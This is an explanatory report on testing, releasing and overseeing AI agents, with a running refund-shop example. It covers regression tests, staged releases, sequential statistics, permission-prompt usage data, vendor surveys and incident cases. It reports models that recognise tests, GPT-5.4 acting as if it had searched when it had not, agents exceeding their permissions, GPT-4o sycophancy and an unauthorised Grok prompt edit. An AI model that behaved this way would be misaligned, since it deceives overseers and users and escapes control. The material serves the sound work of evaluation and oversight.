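Sheng and Lu studied programming tasks, where running the code shows whether an answer is right. They tested five updates within families of small open models, and each update raised average accuracy. On a set of 500 short tasks, each new model failed between 17 and 40 that the old one had solved. They also tried to predict which answers would regress, using signals such as the new model's confidence, but no signal worked across all tasks and updates. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model gave a clear net gain in one of the three examples they describe. That gain was 1.8 points, or three problems out of 164.

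Edits to instructions can do similar damage. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that well-meant additions to a prompt improved some measures and worsened others, with the measures including compliance with a strict output format and citation of sources. If the shop edits its prompt to ask for a warmer tone, it should rerun the refund cases as well as read a few replies.

All these studies score single answers. An agent may take a different path each time, so each of its test cases needs more runs. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) proposes three verdicts for such tests: pass, fail and inconclusive. He estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 a run for a complex agent, a suite of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for each change. A hundred runs is about right if the old pass rate is already known, but comparing two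 measured versions at 90% and 80% takes more than 200 runs of each. In an evaluation of his own tool, Bhardwaj reports that stopping each test as soon as the answer is clear reduced the number of runs by 78%.

### Copied traffic and staged release

Customers keep asking new things, so a fixed test set slowly goes out of date. In shadow mode, the new version receives a copy of each live ticket and records what it would do, while the old version still serves customers. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, recommends shadow mode before any clinical tool goes live because it reveals things that old data cannot, such as how many alerts staff will face. Shadow mode also suits changes to safeguards. The company gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) shows administrators how a new usage limit would affect real traffic before the limit blocks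 anything.

Shadow mode is less informative for an agent that holds conversations. If version 2 would ask for a photo where version 1 pays at once, the customer never sees the question, so never answers it. The shop can compare the two versions' first decisions on each ticket, but not how the ticket would have ended under version 2.

To learn that, the shop needs a staged release, also called a canary release. At the streaming companies that *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes, the first group to get a new version is tiny and randomly chosen. An agent that can alter records may need more care. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests that shadow mode or approval of individual actions may suit such an agent better than splitting the traffic. For example, the shop might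 have a person approve version 2's first few hundred emails.

Both versions should run on the same days, with customers assigned to them at random. Otherwise the shop might compare version 2 in the January returns season with version 1 in November. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the data can shift even during the comparison period.

### How long the staged release has to run

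Suppose version 1 pays a wrong refund in 2% of conversations, and the shop wants to know if version 2 has raised this to 3%. The number of conversations needed for each version is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 holds false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. So

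*n* = 2.80² × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,800

If version 2 receives 500 conversations a day, this takes about eight days. If version 1 handles nine times as many in the same period, its rate is known more precisely, so version 2 needs only about 2,500 conversations, which takes five days.

The prompt-testing protocol in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* sends 5% to 10% of traffic to the new version for 24 to 48 hours. Two days would give the shop 1,000 conversations, enough to detect a rise to about 4% but not one to 3%. A short trial like this catches large faults, but a clean result is only weak evidence that there are no modest ones.

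Over eight days at 500 conversations a day, a rise of one percentage point in the wrong-refund rate causes about 40 extra wrong refunds, worth at most 2,000 dollars under the refund limit. Releasing version 2 to all 5,000 daily customers would cause ten times as many over the same period. Checking the results may cost more than the refunds, since someone or something has to decide whether the refund in each of several thousand conversations was wrong.

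### Why daily checks need a different test

Nobody at the shop will wait eight days without looking. But each look at the 5% level is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent looks, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Repeatedly testing a growing pile of data raises the chance of a false alarm, though more slowly than independent tests would, because each day's total includes the previous day's data. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), five looks at accumulating data produced false alarms 16.5% of the time, where five independent looks would give 23%. Constant checking produces even more false alarms. When *Who Drifted* (2026) applied an ordinary test to a rolling window of grades after every new observation, the test raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

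A standard confidence interval holds only at a sample size chosen in advance, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains. Sequential tests allow a look at any time. In a simple one for the shop, a score starts at 1 and changes after every conversation:

- a wrong refund multiplies it by 0.03 ÷ 0.02, or 1.5
- any other result multiplies it by 0.97 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.99

The score measures how much better a 3% error rate fits the results than a 2% rate does. If the true rate is 2%, the score's expected value stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The shop can therefore check the score after every ticket and stop the release if it reaches 20, without raising the risk of a false alarm over the whole trial above 5%.

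After 500 conversations with 10 wrong refunds, the score would be 0.38. With 25 wrong refunds, it would be above 190, and the shop would have stopped version 2 on the first day. If the true rate is 3%, the alarm comes after roughly 1,400 conversations on average, or three days. This test assumes that version 1's rate is exactly 2%; a test that estimates both rates from live data needs more conversations. The shop should also set an end date for the trial, since a harmless version may never trigger an alarm.

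Netflix uses sequential tests to stop faulty software releases automatically. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that these tests have caught bugs and slowdowns before they reached all users. This is the company's account of its own method, and its devices report such faults quickly, whereas a wrong refund may go unnoticed until someone reviews the ticket.

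### Setting the rollback threshold

The team should write down the rollback threshold before the trial, so that a disappointing result can't influence it. Some events, such as an email that contains another customer's order, call for a rollback the first time they happen. Others call for one only when they exceed a set rate. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists leakage alerts and abnormal patterns of tool calls among its triggers. There is little evidence on where to set the thresholds, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* treats rollback margins as something to test by experiment rather than set by convention. Whoever sets the thresholds also has to say who may roll the system back outside working hours.

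Rollback cannot undo refunds already paid, so *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* calls for procedures to compensate for completed actions. Returning to the old version also brings back its faults. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 turned 21.8% of all grades from right to wrong, while the upgrade turned 6.7% from right to wrong.

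After a rollback, the failures that led to it should be added to the fixed test set. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) builds its regression suite from core workflows and previously observed failures, and compares each new configuration with earlier results. The comparison is meant to find broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal, rather than to require identical wording.

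### Tests built from real conversations

A good score can mislead if the test cases differ from the cases the system handles in use. *Evaluation and Monitoring* describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its vendor reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. Researchers at one hospital system measured 0.63 on their own patients, after hundreds of health systems had already installed the model.

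In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a way to forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave after release. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, which served as the forecast. After release, the team ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the results. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

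When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the categories that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the simulation was correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests. Those tests use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did not beat the simplest forecast overall, which was that every rate would stay the same. Many rates barely changed, and the simulation's errors were larger than those changes.

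GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and say they have since fixed the suspected main cause.

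Tools make an agent hard to test. The shop can replay a ticket, but it can't let version 2 issue real refunds, and a fake payment service may not behave like the real one. In a separate experiment with coding agents, Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. A second model, shown one real and one simulated run, mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original run, the matching code, a store of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

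OpenAI ran this study on its own models, using data that outsiders cannot see. The team also tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. An outside evaluator could therefore use public conversations to get a rough forecast. The shop is in a better position because it already has its own tickets.

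### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it does in real use. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked which came from tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional test runs as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made the tests recognizable. On the share labelled as tests and two related measures, simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

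Recognising a test does not prove that a model changed its behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took real coding tasks from staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and ran them in the institute's testing software, which separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. If an ordinary task makes a model suspicious, it should also do so in real use, so the test is still a fair sample. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) collects fresh test transcripts from each model it examines, so that the measurement reflects that model's own behaviour.

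Some developers count how often a model mentions being tested. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model called Beam did so about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use. The exception was tests that try to talk it out of its rules, where pointing out the attempt may be a good response. This count misses cases where a model notices a test but doesn't mention it. For the shop, the easiest precaution is to use real tickets, with their original typing errors and order numbers, and to avoid placeholder customer names such as "Test User".

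### Leaked answers and drifting graders

A high test score may reflect memory if the model's training data included the questions and answers. Published benchmarks are most exposed to this kind of leak, but a shop's private cases can also leak if its supplier trains on customer data. A milder leak happens when staff adjust the instructions until every test case passes. The shop can reduce both problems by keeping some cases away from the people who write the instructions and adding tickets more recent than the model's training data.

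Several thousand conversations are too many for people to grade, so operators often have a language model grade them. The models in the study by Yu and colleagues were also graders, and their grades shifted with each update. In 18% of one set of regressions, the new model reasoned correctly but gave a score that contradicted its reasoning. If the shop's grader began to fail one more conversation in every hundred, the measured rate of wrong refunds would rise from 2% to 3% even though the agent hadn't changed.

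Grading both versions over the same days with the same grader limits how much a change in the grader affects the comparison, since a stricter grader should mark both down. It does not help with long-term monitoring, which compares today's rate with last month's. For that, the shop can have the grader regrade a fixed set of old conversations at intervals. If those grades change, the grader has changed. *Who Drifted* uses a stream of such "anchor" items to distinguish a change in the system from a change in the grader, with a sequential test to control false alarms.

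### Which change needs which test

Running every test after every edit would cost so much that staff would start to skip them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* runs its frozen suite when the supplier or model version changes, when prompts or the ranking of retrieved documents change, and after major updates to the documents. An agent needs a longer list. For the shop, it could look like this:

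| Change | Before release | During release and afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Full fixed set with several runs per case; replayed conversations; planted attacks; shadow mode | Staged release long enough to detect the smallest rise that matters |
| Instructions | Full fixed set, including cases that seem unrelated | Short staged release |
| New tool or wider permission | New cases for the tool; planted attacks that combine it with existing permissions | Approval of its first uses, then staged release |
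| Retrieved documents | Cases that depend on the changed text; full set after a major revision | Ordinary measurement |
| Safeguard | Harmful and harmless cases, to count both kinds of error | Shadow mode before it blocks anything |
| Grader | Conversations that people have already graded | Fixed conversations, graded again at intervals |
| Unannounced supplier update | None possible | A small fixed set every day; the full set if its results move |

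Changes in how a system is used can also call for retesting. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends watching the pattern of tool calls and rerunning stress tests when it shifts, even if nobody has knowingly changed the system.

### Rare harms

Suppose the shop tests version 2 with 300 tickets that try to extract customer data, and none succeeds. If each ticket has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the result is still compatible with a success rate that high. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 such tickets would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

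As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that a harm occurs in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, the shop would need 300,000 conversations without that harm. At 500 conversations a day, that would take 600 days, and the model would have changed long before then.

Even large samples can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. They suggest oversampling the kinds of conversation where trouble is more likely, then correcting the estimate for the imbalance. This requires some idea of where the trouble lies, and it fails when the new version can do things that no earlier version could, as Version 2 can with its email tool. The shop's old tickets come from an agent that could not send email, so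 staff have to invent the attacks themselves, and the tests will cover only the attacks they think of.

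## Usage data and surveys from organisations that run AI agents

Records of agents at work include events that no tester anticipated. But users choose their own settings and tasks, so it is hard to separate the effect of a setting from the habits of the people who choose it. The most detailed records come from Anthropic, which sells the agent it studies, and they mostly cover programming.

### How users answer permission prompts

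Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. The company suspects that many users click without reading, but a high approval rate isn't enough to establish this. If five prompts in every 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only those five would approve 99.5%. Better evidence is that most of 1,053 testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

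Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections must come from users who wanted the work done another way, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch dangers, but it does suggest that they read plans. An operator with few reviewers might therefore have them review plans, as long as something else keeps the agent to the plan they approved.

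Many users stop permission prompts from appearing. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Shell commands can do almost anything on a computer that its user can. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

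These rules are often broader than they look. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, though it is unclear from its wording whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. A programmer who allows commands that start with "python" may be thinking of one test script, but Python can also delete files or send them elsewhere. Auto mode ignores such rules while it is on.

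Bypassing the prompts is safer when the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Anthropic describes this option in its earlier engineering post. It takes more effort than switching the prompts off, because the sandbox needs new configuration for each new capability. Anthropic does not report how many of the bypassed sessions ran in an isolated environment.

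### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done in manual and automatic sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the action was and, separately, from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for it. For severity, 0 meant a reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

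Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The difference between the two modes' harm rates may depend on how sessions are flagged, however. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of which involve serious unrequested harm, so the two modes are equally safe. If the safety systems flag 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions are 24 ÷ 381 = 6.3% for manual and 24 ÷ 1,000 = 2.4% for automatic. Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag or how many sessions of each kind it graded.

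Users had also chosen their mode, since auto mode became the default only in August, and those who switched early may have had different tasks or more experience. The scale for requests also doesn't suit approvals well, because someone who clicks "approve" has consented to an action without having asked for it. Anthropic does not report how often human graders agreed with the model. The comparison does not suggest that removing the prompts made sessions more dangerous, but it is weak evidence that auto mode made them more than twice as safe.

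### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they use it more. Among users who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share was over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions.

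Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. New users did so in about 5% of turns and the most experienced in about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. The Decoder played down the second trend, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

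Other explanations also fit the data. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within five months of signing up averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Some of the rise in interruptions also comes from the agent pausing less often for approval, because users have less reason to interrupt an agent that keeps stopping to ask.

The most common reason for interrupting the agent was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic lists five reasons, and stopping a dangerous action is not among them, although the list is incomplete. The interruptions show that people follow the work closely enough to correct it. It is less certain whether they would stop a harmful command in time, particularly as half of all turns last no more than about 45 seconds.

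Anthropic also had a model classify 998,481 tool calls made by customers' own agents. The model estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had some human involvement, and 0.8% were irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. People who checked the classifications found that the model sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats those figures as upper bounds. But Anthropic can't see reviews that happen later inside a customer's company.

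### Whether to require approval of every action

Anthropic uses these results to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action. It says such rules create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that policymakers should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. The approval rates and the tester experiment both support the worry that constant prompts achieve little. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though the difference may partly reflect which customers chose auto mode.

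There is still a reasonable case for approval rules. Approval comes before an action, while an interruption usually comes after it has started, which is too late if the refund agent has already emailed the wrong customer. Outsiders can also check compliance more easily, because the trace shows whether each action was approved. It is hard to test whether someone is "in a position to intervene" until they need to.

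Programming is also a poor guide to other work. Anthropic acknowledges that people can test and review code before releasing it, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing the work. In those fields, the shift from approving an agent's actions to watching it work might therefore be slower or less safe.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the rule covers only irreversible actions. These make up 0.8% of calls, so a reviewer would see one prompt for every 125 they would see under a rule that covered every call, and would have less reason to click by reflex. But nearly half the calls in that data are for software engineering. Much of the shop's work is refunds and emails, which are hard to take back, so the shop would need a narrower rule, like the approval it already requires for larger refunds.

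### When changes outrun reviewers

People who approve changes to a system can be overwhelmed in the same way. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a set of edits that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

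The company reached its target after ten months, by which time it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Review changed as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share reviewed by an automated reviewer | About 19% | About 84% |
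| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The number of pull requests with no human review grew faster than the percentages suggest because the total tripled. If both sets of figures share a baseline, it rose from 0.11 × 1 = 0.11 to 0.32 × 3.1 = 0.99, a ninefold increase to about the company's entire output at the start. By the same calculation, the number of pull requests with a written comment rose by about two thirds. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

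The measured quality of the code did not fall. Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before and were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss outages, defects that surface late, and code that becomes harder to maintain. The automated reviewers may also have caught problems that people no longer looked for. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and pushed strongly for their use, so few organisations will have seen as large a change.

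Approving a change without comment also makes the change record less useful, because it shows the same name and time whether the approver studied the change for an hour or only glanced at it.

Open-source projects show a similar but less uniform decline in code review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific accounts must be responsible for it. Among accounts that run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Coding agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so they can't explain all of these accounts' low review rate.

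*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that contributors closed most pull requests written by a person with AI without explicit review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 developers, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common, but only 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

### What four vendor surveys asked

Usage data of this quality exist mainly for programming. Most numbers on agents elsewhere in a business come from surveys, and security vendors pay for most of those. Delinea (2026) ran one on access to company data, and Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* describes another by 1Password. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) covers in detail a survey that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted for Cequence.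 Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* includes one from Illumio.

| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Delinea | Control of access for people, machines and agents | 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees, in eight countries, at firms of at least 500 people |
| 1Password | Password and credential management | 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms |
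| Cequence | Protection for applications and programming interfaces | 202 IT and security leaders at firms of at least 1,000 people that are deploying or evaluating agents |
| Illumio | Software that contains intrusions | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers |

The gap between organisations' general claims and their specific practices is the interesting result in every survey except 1Password's. In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents said they had visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. In Delinea's, 99.7% of organisations had a formal policy on what data AI may access. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that about 51% check access against that policy in real time, and 42% have no automatic way to remove access when a session ends.

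In EMA's survey, 48.5% of respondents said they were "very confident" that their agents have no more access than they need, but only 32.7% said they give agents least-privilege access for each task. Another 38.1% give agents broad standing access and review it periodically, 7.9% give broad standing access and rarely or never review it, nearly 11% give agents all the permissions of whoever deployed them, and almost 9% have no consistent process. So at least 15.8% of respondents (48.5 − 32.7) were very confident without giving agents least-privilege access for each task.

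Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports a much larger gap, 94% against 33%, because it counts the 45.5% who were only "somewhat confident" as confident. That definition is generous, and a manager who is somewhat confident about access that the firm reviews every quarter isn't obviously mistaken.

In the same survey, 46% of organisations could not easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's activity over the past 30 days, and 47% could not reliably list all the agents they ran. Only 34.2% checked an agent's authority at the moment it acted, which complete mediation requires.

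### Why the rates differ so much

All four sponsors also asked about agents that had strayed or caused trouble. Three of their surveys, and one that the Cloud Security Alliance conducted for the vendor Zenity, produced these figures:

| Sponsor | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Delinea | An AI tool or agent accessed sensitive data beyond its task, reported or suspected, in the past year | 87% |
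| Cequence | An agent acted outside its intended scope, near misses included | 65% |
| Zenity | An agent exceeded its intended permissions | 53% |
| 1Password | Agents reach data outside their approval | About 40% |
| Cequence | An out-of-scope action had a measurable impact | 29% |

The reported share of companies with a problem ranges from 29% to 87%, and much of the difference comes from wording. Delinea's headline figure is that 87% of organisations "saw" such access, but the question also covered suspected cases. According to Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?*, about three quarters of those respondents had confirmed it, or about 65% of all respondents.

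Secondhand reports add further errors. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* gives the 29% with measurable impact as a share of the companies where an agent had exceeded its scope, which would make it only 19% of the whole sample. But TechInformed also reports that 36% had a near miss. The two figures add up to 65%, the share of all companies where an agent had exceeded its scope, so both must be shares of everyone surveyed.

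Survey answers about "visibility" also depend on the wording of the question. In a survey for Token Security, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 68% of respondents had high confidence in their visibility into agents, yet 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that only 23% claimed "full" visibility when Rubrik, another vendor, surveyed more than 1,600 leaders. Words such as "full", "every" and "always" can lead conscientious respondents to answer no, so part of any gap between answers to general and specific questions comes from the wording.

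EMA surveyed only firms that were deploying or evaluating agents, so its 65% figure is not an estimate for companies in general. The Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, found in March 2026 that 38% of respondents' organisations had adopted agentic AI fully or partly, according to ASIS International. EMA's sample of 202 was also small. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share of firms with least privilege could easily be anywhere from about 26% to 39%.

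The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit organisation, but vendors paid for both of its April 2026 surveys, one for Token Security and one for Zenity. IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of the 418 respondents to the Token Security survey had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) gives a figure of 47% for the Zenity survey. The surveys came out in the same month, so the 18-point difference does not reflect a change in how safe agents were.

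Every sponsor of these surveys sells a remedy for the problem it measured. The sponsor chooses the questions and the headline, and might never publish a survey showing that customers were already well protected. Agreement among several vendors is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because they all have the same reason to find a gap in protection. Comparing two answers from the same respondents is more reliable than relying on either answer alone, since an unrepresentative sample distorts both. The surveys therefore support the general pattern, that more respondents give general assurances than report specific controls, much better than they support any particular percentage.

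Few surveys come from organisations with no security product to sell, and those mostly measure adoption. Gartner (2025), which sells research and advice, surveyed 360 IT application leaders in May and June 2025. Of these, 75% were piloting, deploying or already using some form of agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones. These figures are more than a year old and don't measure permissions or records. Nearly all the survey evidence on those subjects comes from vendors.

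### Who answers for an agent

The surveys also suggest that many organisations haven't settled who is accountable. 1Password asked who is held responsible when an agent causes harm, and respondents named a range of job titles. About 5% named the agent itself, and 65% thought the responsibility belonged with someone other than the person who currently has it.

Clubic reports that nearly all the organisations in Delinea's survey require a named person to approve AI's access to a new confidential source, at least for some uses. But only 36% of IT respondents could always trace access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it.

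Even the sponsors disagree about who should be responsible. SecureWorld considers it a weakness that chief information or technology officers approve 54.5% of agent deployments and security chiefs only 15.8%. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio would make the business leader who approved the use responsible for the outcome, and the security chief responsible for the limits. Jason Meller of 1Password would hold whoever authorised the agent's access responsible. At the shop, that might be the support manager, the security chief or the developer who issued the key, so the shop has to decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong.

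One survey, Delinea (2026), compares respondents' confidence in their access controls with their audit findings. Published in October, it covered 1,000 senior finance leaders in the US and the UK. While 95% were confident that their access controls would withstand an external audit, 26% had audit findings that recurred in consecutive years, so at least 21% were confident despite repeated findings. Only 22% had a single named owner for each application in one system of record. The survey concerned access to business applications in general, including access by people.

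### Where usage data and surveys agree

Usage data and surveys both show access that lasts longer than it is needed. Half of Claude Code's command-line users have standing rules that skip the permission prompt, and 40% of the developers in 1Password's survey give agents persistent access to systems and secrets. Both sources also show people bypassing approval. In Delinea's survey, 76% of employees outside IT admitted they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. This is probably the section's best-supported finding, because Anthropic's logs record what users did and Delinea's employees had little reason to exaggerate their own rule-breaking.

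In an earlier survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, Delinea found that 90% of organisations press their security teams to loosen identity controls for AI projects. Among Illumio's respondents, 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year ago. Anthropic's data show a shift in the same direction, although in Claude Code the individual user makes the choice.

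The survey and usage data agree less closely on human review. In the Token Security survey, 53% of organisations said that their agents act alone on low-risk tasks and that people review riskier actions. Anthropic found less human involvement as tasks became more complex. These findings can both be true because complex tasks are not necessarily risky, but an operator should check its traces to see whether people review the riskier actions as its policy requires.

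The surveys also sound far more alarming than the usage data, with most companies reporting a stray agent while Anthropic finds most actions harmless. The units explain much of this. Take an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day and goes out of scope once in every 100,000 calls. Over a year, the chance of at least one out-of-scope call is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁶⁵'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

Almost every company with such an agent could truthfully report an incident, even though 99.999% of the agent's calls were in order.

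Neither the usage data nor the surveys yet show that tighter permissions prevent incidents. EMA's report asserts that excess access explains its 65% figure. EMA could begin to test this by comparing how often agents strayed at the roughly 66 of its 202 firms that had least-privilege access with how often they did at the other 136. SecureWorld's account of the report gives only the overall figure. The comparison would still leave some doubt, because firms that limit access carefully may also watch their agents more closely and notice more problems.

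## Case reports of changes and permissions that went wrong

Case reports can explain how a company's agent went wrong, while surveys can count how many companies this happened to. The most detailed reports come from the companies whose systems failed, which know the most about what happened but also choose what to disclose. Four of the cases below concern faulty changes and two concern excessive access.

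### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes to the model's training, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal. A reward signal is a score that training pushes the model to raise, and the new one was based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

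OpenAI had tested the new version's skill, behaviour and safety, and experienced staff had tried it in hands-on sessions. The company had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The test scores were generally good and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none flagged sycophancy, and no pre-release test measured it. OpenAI gave the test scores and A/B results more weight than the testers' doubts.

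The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, much the same signal that training had just overweighted. A model that agrees with people too readily tends to get good ratings. Few customers complain about getting a refund, so the shop would have the same problem if it judged its refund agent by customer satisfaction.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and knew by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night, staff edited the model's instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted roughly five days in total.

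Afterwards, OpenAI said it would let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when an A/B test looked good. It added sycophancy to its pre-release tests and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

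### xAI's changes to Grok's instructions, May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed its instructions to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, the change was unauthorised and had circumvented the company's review process for such edits.

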